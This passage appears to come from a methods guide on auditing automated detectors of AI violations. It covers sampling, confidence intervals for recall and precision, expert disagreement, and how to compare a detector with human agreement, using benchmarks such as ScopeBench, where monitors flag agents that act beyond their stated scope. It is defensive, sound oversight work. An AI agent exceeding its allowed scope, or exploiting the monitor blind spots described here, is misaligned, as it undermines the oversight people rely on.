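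Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DEPTHBENCHCAD*, found the opposite pattern of errors to the one in ScopeBench. They tested five AI systems that write programs for computer-aided design, and an automated detector checked whether each design still worked after someone changed its dimensions. The "violations" are design failures, not safety breaches, but the statistics are the same. The researchers sampled 20 records for every combination of system, type of edit and detector verdict, which makes 40 strata and 800 records. Two experts labelled each record without seeing the verdict, then agreed on a final label. The weighted results were:

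| System | Failure rate, expert | Failure rate, detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 9.1% | 9.6% | 95.0% | 100% |
| S2 | 21.5% | 21.5% | 100% | 100% |
| S3 | 32.6% | 31.9% | 100% | 97.7% |
| S4 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 100% | 95.2% |
| S5 | 48.3% | 44.6% | 100% | 92.4% |

For the three systems that failed most often, the detector raised no false alarms in the sample but missed some failures. This made the systems look slightly better than they were, whereas the ScopeBench detector's false alarms make agents look worse. This detector's error was largest for the worst system, so it also narrowed the gap between systems, but it kept them in the right order.

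The apparently smooth decline in recall is based on only a few errors. The expert sample has 80 unflagged records for each system, and the published rates correspond to roughly one miss for S3, three for S4 and five for S5. Failures were also common, so there were many correct flags and each miss lowered recall only a little. The same few misses would have lowered it much more if only 1% of the records had been failures.

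### What weighting can't correct

Weighting assumes that the labelled records in each stratum are a random sample of that stratum. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* calls this assumption "missing at random". If anything besides the detector's verdict affects which records the expert checks, the evaluator has to include it in the weights.

In ScopeBench, for example, the number of flagged records ranged from 16 for one agent model to 61 for another. Caldwell and colleagues made sure their sample covered all the models, but they weighted it only by verdict. That weighting is fine if they drew at random within each verdict. If they had taken equal numbers of flags from every model, the model with 16 flags would have had too much influence on the estimated precision.

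Weights that come from a planned design are correct by construction, as *proxymate* (2026), a method for validating automated labels, points out. But the more the weights vary, the less certain the estimates become. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same certainty:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

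For ScopeBench, the effective sample size is about 83 out of 100, so the loss is modest. For the 32 clinical-trial cases, it is only about 12, because the eight or so cases from the largest group carry 82% of the weight. These figures are a guide to how uncertain averages over the whole sample are. They don't show how uncertain recall is, because that depends mainly on how many misses the expert finds.

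It is therefore worth checking whether a few records dominate a result. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest by measuring how much each labelled item influences the estimate and flagging estimates that depend heavily on a few high-weight positives. In a small audit, an evaluator can check this by hand, changing one unflagged record from clean to violation and recalculating recall.

### What a paper needs to publish

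Readers can redo the weighting if a paper gives the number of records in each stratum, the number labelled from each, and the four counts for each. If the strata are flagged and unflagged records, one two-by-two table contains all the counts, because each row is a stratum. Caldwell and colleagues publish everything needed, but readers have to combine figures from different parts of the paper.

Studies with finer strata need to report more detail for readers to reproduce their weighted results. DepthBenchCAD has 40 strata, so a single table of totals would not be enough. Wang and colleagues give the sample size for each of the detector's five labels, but not how often the detector used each label in the full set, so readers can only infer the weighted recall.

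Papers should also say how many sampled records had no usable label. MUSE's sample started with 170 answers, but 30 had no valid verdict from the detector. If a stratum loses records like this, the evaluator should divide by the number labelled, not the number drawn. Doing so assumes that the lost records resemble the rest.

When a sample is stratified by the detector's verdict, three figures are enough to estimate recall: the share of all records that the detector flags, the detector's precision, and the share of unflagged records that are violations.

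recall = (flag rate × precision) ÷ [flag rate × precision + (1 − flag rate) × share of violations among unflagged records]

For ScopeBench these are 27.3%, 72% and 0%. Papers often report only the first two, but without the third, readers can't tell whether a recall figure is raw or weighted.

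## How much can a small sample show about missed violations?

The ScopeBench expert found no violations among 50 unflagged records, so the estimated recall is 100%. But nobody labelled the other 832 unflagged records, and some could be violations. If 20 of the 882 unflagged records were violations, recall would be about 92%, and a random sample of 50 would still have about a 31% chance of containing none of them.

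A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the sample reasonably well. If an evaluator drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the method's coverage. Some common methods have coverage far below 95% when the sample is small and the rate is near 0% or 100%.

### The rule of three

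Suppose a share p of the unflagged records are violations. Each record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n records are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest violation rate that is still plausible after n clean records, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

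p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the "rule of three", which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand recommended to medical researchers in 1983. For 50 clean records it gives 6% (the exact figure is 5.8%).

The rule gives a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at one end. The usual two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, so the 3 becomes about 3.7. The exact limit for 50 clean records is then 7.1%.

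The same reasoning applies to a detector that raises no false alarms. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested detectors on records from a simulated customer-support desk, some with a deliberately inserted fault. One detector flagged none of the 100 clean records, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real records had faults, its precision would be 100% with the observed false-alarm rate of zero, but only 55% with a rate of 3.6%.

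### Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion p from n records is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. If p is 0 or 1, the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this happening for some models on a 20-question benchmark. In the paper's simulations, the interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

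The Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible count. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% chance. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a count no higher than the observed one has a 2.5% chance. If the detector catches all n violations, the lower limit for recall is the nth root of 0.025.

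The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates its width from each candidate rate, not from the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

When the detector catches all n violations, the lower limit simplifies to n ÷ (n + 3.84).

The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, so it is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is designed to give about 95% coverage on average. For samples of 20, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) reports average coverage of 97.7% for Clopper-Pearson, 95.3% for Wilson and 85.1% for the textbook interval.

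The difference between the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson limits matters most in very small samples. In the clinical study of overconfident medical answers, the detector caught all six violations in Afrasyab's set for estimating recall. Afrasyab reports the Wilson lower limit on recall, 0.61; the Clopper-Pearson limit is 0.54. A detector that misses 40% of violations would still catch all six about 5% of the time. Adding the eight or so violations from the earlier 120-item set, all of which the detector caught, would raise the Clopper-Pearson limit only to about 0.77.

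One disputed label also changes the result noticeably in a sample this small. If a response counts as a violation when at least one of the three clinicians called it unsafe, the detector caught seven of eight violations, and Afrasyab's interval runs from 0.53 to 0.98.

### Recall and precision in ScopeBench

The ScopeBench detector caught all 36 violations in the sample. If we treat them as a simple random sample of all violations, the lower limit on recall is 90% by either method.

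That limit is too optimistic because Caldwell and colleagues sampled records by the detector's verdict. All 36 violations came from the flagged half, which can't contain missed violations. Labelling more flagged records would raise the count from 36 to 72 or 144 and push the apparent limit toward 100% without checking any more unflagged records for misses.

The evidence about misses comes from the sample of 50 unflagged records. Based on that sample, the violation rate among all 882 unflagged records could be as high as 7.1%, or about 63 missed violations. With an estimated 238 correct flags, recall could be as low as 238 ÷ (238 + 63), or 79%.

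Precision is uncertain too. The expert confirmed 36 of 50 flags, which gives a Wilson interval of 58% to 83%, or 193 to 273 correct flags. With 63 misses, recall would be about 75% if 193 flags were correct and 81% if 273 were. Precision is unlikely to be as low as 58% while misses are as high as 63, so 75% is a very cautious estimate. Most of the uncertainty about recall comes from the unflagged half.

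### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

Evaluators often use the bootstrap when a measure has no simple interval formula. They draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled records, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

If the labelled sample contains no missed violations, no bootstrap resample can contain one. Recall is therefore 100% in every resample, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Drawing more resamples doesn't change this, and neither does resampling the flagged and unflagged groups separately.

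The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are a few errors. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that when the true rate was 95%, bootstrap intervals rarely reached 95% coverage with samples of up to 250. Anglin corrects this by adding one invented success and one invented failure before resampling. For F1, this means adding one record to each of the four cells in the two-by-two table. In the simulations, the correction brought coverage to about 95% in almost every condition.

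Anglin tested the remedy on simple random samples. Applying it separately to the two halves of the ScopeBench sample puts the lower limit on recall at about 80%, close to the 79% above. Another option is to use bootstrap intervals for most results but Clopper-Pearson intervals when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, as Mohammadi does.

### The discard-pile test in legal document review

Lawyers have had to estimate recall from samples for decades. In a US lawsuit, each side must search its own files, which can number in the millions, for documents relevant to the other side's requests. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, describe an early study by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which lawyers searched until they were confident they had found 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had not retrieved and estimated that the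 lawyers had found only about 20% of the relevant ones.

In legal document review, sampling only the discarded documents is now a standard check. Lawyers call the share of these documents that are relevant "elusion", which corresponds to the violation rate among unflagged records. Elusion is easier to estimate than recall because every labelled document counts toward the estimate.

Low elusion doesn't necessarily mean high recall. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, a guide from an association of e-discovery specialists, considers two collections of 150,000 documents. In each, lawyers have discarded 100,000 documents, and a sample of 383 from the discarded pile contains five relevant ones. The 95% interval for elusion is about 0.4% to 3%, so the pile contains about 400 to 3,000 relevant documents.

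In the first collection, the lawyers had already found 30,000 relevant documents, so recall is between 91% and 99%. In the second, they had found only 4,000, so the same sample result puts recall between 57% and 91%.

### Webber's comparison of recall intervals

Webber studied how to calculate a confidence interval for recall when the evaluator samples retrieved and discarded documents separately, as Caldwell and colleagues did with flagged and unflagged records.

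In one of Webber's examples, 1,000 of the 2,000 retrieved documents are relevant, as are 3,000 of the 100,000 discarded ones, so true recall is 25%. An evaluator who samples 100 documents from each group will estimate recall at 31% on average, because chance errors in the sample of discarded documents raise the estimate more than they lower it. About one time in 20, that sample will contain no relevant documents and the estimate will be 100%.

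Webber tested nine methods on simulated collections. The table shows the average coverage of seven 95% intervals in two settings. One setting imitates large legal collections with few relevant documents, and the other uses small collections where the evaluator labels a large share of the documents.

| Method | Large legal collections | Small collections |
|---|---|---|
| Treat recall as a simple proportion | 70% | 93% |
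| Bell curve, with a separate error for each pile | 86% | 93% |
| The same, adding one to each count | 90% | 95% |
| The same, adding two to each count | 83% | 93% |
| Koopman's interval for a ratio of two proportions | 95% | 97% |
| Beta distribution for each pile | 95% | 92% |
| Beta-binomial distribution for each pile | 95% | 95% |

The first method gives ScopeBench a lower limit of 90%. The second, like the ordinary bootstrap, gives an interval of zero width when the discarded sample contains nothing relevant. It can also give impossible values, such as an upper limit of 107% for one team's recall in a legal search competition.

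Webber recommends the last method. Applied to ScopeBench, it works as follows:

1. Add half a violation and half a clean record to the expert's counts in each half of the sample. This gives 36.5 violations out of 51 flagged records and 0.5 out of 51 unflagged ones.
2. Draw a plausible number of violations for all 331 flagged records, and another for all 882 unflagged ones. The beta-binomial distribution determines how likely each number is, given the expert's labels.
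3. Calculate recall from the two numbers.
4. Repeat this 40,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results. If the sample contained no misses, set the upper limit to 100%.

The lower limit for ScopeBench is about 85%. The half records added in the first step are a prior, an assumption about the rates made before anyone has seen the labels. With no observed misses, that assumption strongly affects the limit. Adding one whole record of each kind instead, which Webber also tested, lowers the limit to about 80%.

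Webber's simulations favour the half-record version because its errors are more evenly balanced between overstating and understating recall. But the simulations measure average performance over many collections, and a safety evaluator may prefer a guarantee. Clopper-Pearson provides a guarantee for the violation rate among unflagged records, which is why the 79% limit is lower. Recall in ScopeBench is probably above 80%, but the 90% limit has no good justification.

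### Intervals for F1 and kappa

F1 isn't a simple proportion, so putting 84% and 100 records into the Wilson formula would be wrong. Any uncertainty about misses also makes F1 uncertain. For simple random samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend adding one to each of the four counts in the table, then using a Dirichlet distribution based on those counts to draw thousands of sets of four proportions that sum to one. The evaluator calculates F1 for each set. In their simulations, intervals from this method had close to the intended coverage, whereas bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

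The same draws can provide an interval for kappa, because kappa also depends only on the four proportions. If the sample was drawn by verdict, the evaluator has to draw the two halves separately and weight them before computing the interval.

Webber's draws can be reused here, since each one fills in the whole table for the 1,213 records. They give these approximate intervals for ScopeBench:

| Measure | Weighted estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
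|---|---|---|
| F1 | 84% | 73% to 90% |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.65 to 0.86 |

Webber suggested extending the method to F1 but did not test its coverage for that measure, so these figures are less reliable than the recall limit. Both intervals extend further below their estimates than above them. The estimates assume the detector missed no violations, and any misses would lower them.

### When records are not independent

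All these intervals treat each labelled record as independent evidence. But ScopeBench has only 30 tasks, and each of its eight models attempted every task six times under a stated scope. If the detector misapplies the rubric for one task, it may miss the same violation in many records.

Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect. If the records fall into clusters of B records on average, it is roughly:

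design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

Here ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that is between clusters. It is 0 if records from the same task are no more alike than any others, and 1 if all records within each task are identical. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

This effect was large in the published results. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within scope in 70% of its 180 records. If those records were independent, the textbook interval would run from 63% to 77%. Caldwell and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead of single records and got an interval from 57% to 82%, about as wide as 54 independent records would give. With six records per task, that implies a ρ of nearly 0.5.

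That figure describes how violations cluster, and the detector's errors may cluster more or less strongly. ρ for the errors can't be estimated from this audit, because a sample with no misses has no variation. If ρ is 0.5 and the 50 unflagged records are spread over all 30 tasks, their effective number is about 38. The upper limit for their violation rate then rises from 7.1% to 9.4%, and the lower limit for recall falls from 79% to 74%. If the 50 records had come from only five tasks, their effective number would be nine and the upper limit for their violation rate would be about 33%. Spreading a sample across many tasks is therefore an easy way to make it more informative.

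When there are enough errors to estimate the clustering, Anglin recommends either adjusting the Wilson interval for the effective sample size and the number of clusters, or using a two-stage bootstrap, which resamples clusters and then records within each cluster. In simulations with 20 people and roughly 30 texts per person, the two-stage bootstrap's intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% when only people were resampled. Both bootstraps included the invented records described above. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for clustered data still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly.

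### Planning the sample size

By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 300 unflagged records with no violations to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate among unflagged records is below 1%. A two-sided interval requires about 370. One violation among the 300 would raise the one-sided upper limit to 1.6%, and the evaluator would then need about 470 records in total, with no further violations, to bring it back to 1%.

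The true rate has to be well below 1% for this plan to have a good chance of success. If 0.5% of the unflagged records are violations, a random sample of 300 will contain no violations only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

The recall implied by a 1% limit depends on how many violations the detector has caught. The table assumes a very large set of records, a known number of correct flags and a detector that wrongly flags 9.5% of clean records. If the detector misses no violations, the first column equals the prevalence.

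| Correct flags as a share of all records | Lower recall limit after 300 clean unflagged records | Clean unflagged records needed for a 90% recall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 97 |
| 5% | 85% | about 460 |
| 1% | 53% | about 2,400 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 24,000 |

The same 300 labels that support a strong claim about recall when violations are common support almost no claim about it when they are rare. At a violation rate of 1%, the detector may have caught 100 violations in 10,000 records, but the roughly 9,000 unflagged records could contain another 90. An evaluator who can't label thousands of records can still report the upper limit on the violation rate among unflagged records, but not as a claim about recall.

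A simple random sample would usually need even more labels. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points takes about 145 violations, which means labeling about 14,500 random records if 1% of records contain violations.

If recall is the main concern, most of the labels should go to unflagged records. Webber found that a split of 20% flagged and 80% unflagged gave close to the narrowest recall interval in a range of conditions. With that split, no misses and precision again at 72%, the lower recall limit for ScopeBench would have been about 86% instead of 79%. But the evaluator would have had only 20 flagged records for estimating precision. If 14 of those flags were correct, the precision interval would run from 48% to 85%.

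Dividing the unflagged records into smaller groups can also reduce how many need labelling. Oard and Webber explain that this helps most when some other signal separates a group with many relevant items from one with very few. A safety evaluator could use a second detector as that signal and label a larger share of the records it flags than of the rest. The evaluator would then have to weight each group separately and allow for missed violations that each group's sample didn't include.

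The evaluator should also choose the sample size before labelling starts. Webber notes that people who test their own system and report only the estimated recall have an incentive to label as few discarded items as possible, because a smaller sample is less likely to reveal a miss. Reporting the lower limit as well removes that incentive. For ScopeBench, ten unflagged records with no violations would give the same 100% recall estimate as 50 do, but the lower limit would drop from 79% to 47%.

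## What if the expert is wrong or experts disagree?

A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error, but it is calculated as if every expert label were correct. Experts make mistakes, and when violations are rare, even a very low expert error rate can make a good detector look poor.

### How errors in the reference distort the scores

Suppose 1,000 items contain 20 violations, and a perfect detector flags exactly those 20. The expert also finds all 20 but wrongly labels 1% of the 980 safe items, about ten, as violations. The expert's labels therefore contain about 30 violations, so the detector's measured recall is only 67%, its F1 is 80% and its kappa is 0.80.

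If the expert instead overlooks 10% of the violations, the reference contains only 18. The detector's other two flags then count as false alarms, so its measured precision is 90%.

| Violations per 1,000 items | Measured recall if the expert mislabels 1% of safe items | Measured precision if the expert overlooks 10% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96% | 90% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 2 | 17% | 90% |

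The expert's wrong violation labels come from the safe items, so every row has eight to ten of them, however few real violations there are. The expert overlooks fewer violations when there are fewer to find, so the effect of these misses on precision stays the same.

Errors that the expert and the detector share are harder to notice because they raise the scores. If both overlook the same two of 20 violations and agree on everything else, measured precision and recall are 100%, although the detector's true recall is 90%.

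If the expert in the ScopeBench audit overlooked 10% of violations, the 36 flags they confirmed would imply that 40 were correct. Four of the 14 false alarms would then be real violations, and precision would be 80% instead of 72%. If the expert had wrongly labeled one unflagged record a violation, it would have counted as a miss and lowered weighted recall to 93%. An expert who mislabels 1% of clean records has about a 40% chance of making this mistake at least once in 50 clean records.

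### Five annotators on 100 ScopeBench records

The separate ScopeBench records give some idea of how much experts differ. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) had five professional penetration testers, all co-authors of the paper, label all 4,897 actions in 100 agent records. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two labellers, was 0.64, and kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.50 to 0.76.

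For ScopeBench, Caldwell and colleagues converted these labels into votes on whole records and compared the majority verdict with their detector's. The majority found violations in 74 of the 100 records. The detector flagged all 74 and nine of the other 26, which gave it 100% recall, 65.4% specificity and 89% precision. Because the majority judged only 26 records clean, the Wilson interval for specificity is wide, from 46% to 81%.

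The testers all agreed on 57 violations and 11 clean records. One or two of them had also labelled eight of the detector's nine false alarms as violations. We can use these counts to calculate how the detector would have scored under stricter and looser definitions of the reference.

| A record is a violation if | Violations | Recall | Precision | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tester marked it | 89 | 92% | 99% | 91% | 0.67 |
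| At least three testers marked it | 74 | 100% | 89% | 65% | 0.74 |
| All five testers marked it | 57 | 100% | 69% | 40% | 0.43 |

The detector's verdicts are the same in every row. It flagged 25 of the 32 records on which the testers disagreed, so it behaved like one of the stricter testers. The number of votes required to count a record as a violation largely determines whether the detector looks precise or prone to false alarms.

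### Detector errors or open questions about the rule?

A split vote can come from carelessness as well as from a real question about the rule, so the agreement of at least one expert tester with the detector is not enough to excuse the eight contested false alarms. A tester only had to mark one action to vote against a whole record, and the records averaged 49 actions. If each of the five testers wrongly marked just one action in 300, more than half of all clean records of that length would get a wrong mark from at least one tester.

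The detector flagged eight of the 15 contested records that the majority had cleared, but only one of the 11 that everyone had cleared. This difference suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain the testers' disagreements, because random slips wouldn't produce it. Long records might, however, because they give both the testers and the detector more chances to err.

For 70 of the 74 records with a majority for violation, the detector cited at least one action that three or more testers had also marked. Comparing the cited actions would also help explain disagreements in contested records. If the detector and the dissenting tester cited the same action, the rule probably needs clarifying, but if they cited different actions, one or both may have made a mistake.

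Sometimes the rule allows more than one answer. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) studied moderation decisions on Reddit, where both authors work. It used one language model to check whether each decision by another model could be justified under the written rules. When the moderation model approved something that human moderators removed, the auditing model classified the approval as defensible about 80% of the time.

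That figure probably overstates how often the moderation model was right. An approval is easy to defend because it only requires that no rule clearly forbids the post, and the auditing model saw the decision it was assessing. O'Herlihy and Català compared the auditing model's assessments with people's ratings on 30 cases and found a correlation of 0.66, which is encouraging but means the assessments could still often be wrong.

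Their experiment with the rules is more convincing. They audited the same 37,286 decisions from one Reddit community under three versions of its rules. With only the rule titles, the auditing model flagged 18.2% of the decisions as cases where the rules could also support the opposite decision. Short descriptions reduced this to 8.8%, and the full text with exceptions and examples to 7.4%. Much of the apparent ambiguity therefore came from leaving out details the community had already written down.

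Adding more labellers can't settle a disagreement about what the rule should be. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six language models to judge chatbot answers, including advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by calling most of this advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. An evaluator has to decide whether the policy forbids such advice before counting either verdict as an error.

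If the rule still doesn't settle a case, evaluators can label the case as undecided. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, marks cases as "decidable" or "underdetermined" under the policy. Evaluators can then report the results twice, counting the undecided cases once as violations and once as clean. The gap between the two results shows how much the undecided cases affect the scores.

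### The excluded clinical reviewer

One of the three physicians in Afrasyab's study called 5.8% of responses unsafe in the 120-item set and 87.8% in the 90-item set. The second set deliberately included extra responses that GPT-5.4-nano had flagged, so some rise was expected. It was more suspicious that the physician gave almost identical written reasons for 79 of the 90 items and marked no response as truncated, while the other two physicians marked 17 and 19. The other two agreed with each other on 97.1% of the items they could judge.

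Afrasyab excluded the third physician's labels for that set. This physician called 87.8% of the items unsafe (all but 11), including at least 35 of the 46 disputed responses that both colleagues considered safe. If this physician had been the only reviewer, the conclusion would have been the opposite, because GPT-5.4-nano would have appeared mostly right about the disputed responses.

The repeated reasons and missing truncation marks would have been visible with only one reviewer. But without the other physicians' labels, nobody could have told whether the 87.8% came from careless labelling or from a set with many unsafe responses. If a single expert had supplied only yes/no labels, there would have been no reasons or truncation marks to check either.

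Excluding a reviewer after seeing the labels is risky because researchers could remove whoever disagrees with them. Here the evidence of the reviewer's careless work was strong, and Afrasyab kept the excluded labels with the study's materials so others could inspect them.

Disagreement alone is a poor reason to exclude an expert. In the 72-item set, two physicians had a kappa of 0.92 with each other, but their kappas with the third were between 0.51 and 0.57. Afrasyab found no sign of careless labelling, so the main analysis included all three. Leaving out the third physician changed recall from six out of six to seven out of seven and precision from 18% to 21%, so the choice made no important difference.

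### Combining several experts

A majority vote works well when experts make mistakes independently. If three experts each mislabel 1% of safe items, the majority mislabels about 0.03%. In the example with 20 violations, this would raise the perfect detector's measured recall from 67% to almost 99%. If each expert overlooks 10% of violations, the majority overlooks 2.8%.

Voting doesn't help when the experts misread the rule in the same way, and it treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous vote. In adjudication, the experts discuss each split or another expert decides it, which can catch an action that most of them overlooked. Adjudication takes longer, and a confident or senior expert may sway the others, so keeping the original votes is important.

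Adjudication is also more useful if the experts record what they disagreed about. *RuleSafe-VL* separates disputes about whether a rule applies to a case from disputes about whether the rules produce a single answer. Correcting a label can resolve the first kind, but the second may require changing the rules.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed estimating each labeller's error rates from the labels themselves. The method starts with a provisional answer for each record, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each labeller misses violations and how often they flag records that contain none. It then recalculates the probability that each record is a violation, giving more weight to reliable labellers, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

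Suppose each expert catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean records, and 2% of records are violations. A record that a single expert labels as a violation has a 65% chance of being one. If exactly two of three experts label it a violation, the chance is 94%. An expert who flags 88% of violations and 88% of clean records adds no information, so the method would end up giving that expert's votes no weight.

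The method needs enough violations to estimate how often each expert misses them, which is a problem when violations are rare. Its basic form also assumes that labellers make errors independently, so it can overestimate their accuracy when they share a misreading. The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, warns in its guidance on diagnostic studies that different models of this general type can fit the same data equally well and still give very different error rates. It recommends reporting results from several models. If the reference's error rates are known from other work, a direct correction is possible, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* lists seven methods.

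Soft labels record the experts' disagreement instead of resolving it. If two of five experts call a record a violation, its label is 0.4, and flagging it counts as 0.4 of a true positive. Precision is then the average label among flagged records. With labels based on the five ScopeBench testers' votes, precision would be between 83% and 89%, depending on how many of the split votes were four to one rather than three to two.

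In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue that soft labels still lose information if each person has to pick one answer. Someone who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable has to choose one, and a detector may choose differently in the same situation. They suggest letting people select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a detector as three ratings without it.

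They also compared five language models as detectors on a set of online comments. The model that agreed best with the majority labels matched the human decisions on 55% of comments, while another would have matched 84%. But this result assumes that 30% of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable, which the data can't confirm. When the researchers assumed 20% or less, the usual method chose the best model, and some of the alternatives did much worse. It is better to collect the extra answers during labelling than to guess them afterwards.

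### Why re-examining only the disagreements raises agreement

If, to save effort, a second expert reviews only the records where the detector and the first expert disagree, measured agreement can rise or stay the same but never fall. A disagreement becomes an agreement if the second expert sides with the detector, and nothing changes if they side with the first expert. The records where the detector and the first expert agreed are not reviewed again, so none of them can become disagreements. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve measured agreement.

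Its guidance gives an example in which a new test and an imperfect older test are used on 220 patients and agree on 211. A reliable third test on the other nine agrees with the new test eight times, so the new test seems to have made only one error. But both tests are also wrong about seven of the 211 patients they agree on.

| | New test against the older test | After re-examining the nine disagreements | Against the truth for all 220 |
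|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Recall | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |

Re-examining the disagreements made the recall estimate less accurate. It added all five patients whom only the older test had missed to the new test's correct flags, but it did not find the six whom both tests had missed.

The FDA considers it useful to know which test was right more often when the two disagreed, as long as nobody uses the answers to revise the original table. Estimating error rates also requires checking at least some of the agreements against a reliable reference. In ScopeBench, a second expert could review the 14 false alarms and random samples of the 36 confirmed flags and 50 clearances, without knowing which group each case came from.

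### Comparing the detector with human agreement

Researchers often compare the detector's kappa with the kappa between two experts and, if the two are similar, conclude that the detector is about as good as a human. This comparison is often less fair than it looks, but it gives useful context, because a detector's kappa of 0.6 means something different when the experts reach 0.9 with each other than when they reach 0.6.

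One problem is that evaluations usually compare the detector with the experts' majority verdict but compare the experts with one another. Suppose five experts and a detector are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and half the records are violations. Two experts have a kappa of 0.64 with each other. The majority of the five is right about 99% of the time, so the detector's kappa with the majority is 0.79. The detector appears better than the experts even though it is only as accurate as each of them.

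A detector can agree with the testers' majority verdict more closely than the testers agree with each other. In the example, the ScopeBench detector's kappa with the majority was 0.74 on whole records, while the published vote counts imply a Fleiss' kappa between 0.51 and 0.67 for the testers on the same records. *ScopeJudge* is therefore wrong to treat the level of agreement among its testers as a ceiling on how closely any detector can match their majority verdict. The ScopeBench detector may still be no more accurate than a typical tester.

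He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for this by scoring each human against the combined ratings of the other humans. They reanalysed three sets of software-related ratings, such as ratings of code summaries. On this fairer comparison, the best detector from each original study scored below the humans overall.

The researchers also looked at the items people disagreed about most, where detectors can seem to outperform humans. If items are chosen because certain people disagreed about them, those people are certain to score badly against one another, whereas the detector's labels didn't affect which items were chosen. To test this, they held one human out and treated that person as the detector. On contested code summaries, the held-out human showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo.

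The comparison can also fail when the two kappas come from different samples. Suppose a detector and two experts each independently mislabel 5% of violations and 5% of clean records. If half the records are violations, any two of the three have a kappa of 0.81. If 5% are violations, the kappa is 0.45. An evaluator who measured the detector's kappa with an expert on the first sample and the experts' kappa with each other on the second would wrongly conclude that the detector was far more reliable than the experts.

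Human agreement and detector performance should also be measured on the same unit. ScopeBench takes the testers' Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 and average F1 of 78% as its reference for human agreement, but both describe individual actions, of which 7.7% were violations. The detector's F1 of 94% describes whole records, of which 74% were violations. Flagging every record would have given an F1 of 85%, so a score above 78% is almost no evidence that the detector matches human agreement.

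*ScopeJudge* makes a better comparison for detectors that judge individual actions. It scores each tester against the majority of the other testers, and each detector against the majority of all five testers on the same actions. The testers' F1 ranged from 63% to 89% and averaged 78%. The best detector reached 66%, above the weakest tester but well below the average.

A detector can also be compared with each expert separately, which avoids the advantage that a combined reference gives it. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the detectors' kappas with individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, close to the range of 0.62 to 0.91 between pairs of experts. These separate comparisons are better evidence that the detectors perform similarly to the experts than the detectors' kappas with the combined labels, which the researchers also report.

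*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests whether a language model can pass as a fourth rater alongside three humans. It subtracts the average human kappa from the model's kappa and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the human kappas. With only three humans, that standard deviation is very uncertain. The test is also easier to pass when the human kappas vary more, so one careless annotator could let a mediocre detector pass.

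## Does the result carry over to new data and to a reported violation rate?

Evaluators audit a hundred records so they can use the detector's verdicts on thousands of others, usually to publish a violation rate or to compare systems. ScopeBench showed that false alarms can inflate the reported rate even when the detector misses no violations.

### Correcting a flagged rate

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for disease screening, which has the same problem. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in a few lines. Flagged records are either violations that the detector caught or clean records that it wrongly flagged, so:

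flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Grouping the terms that contain the true rate gives:

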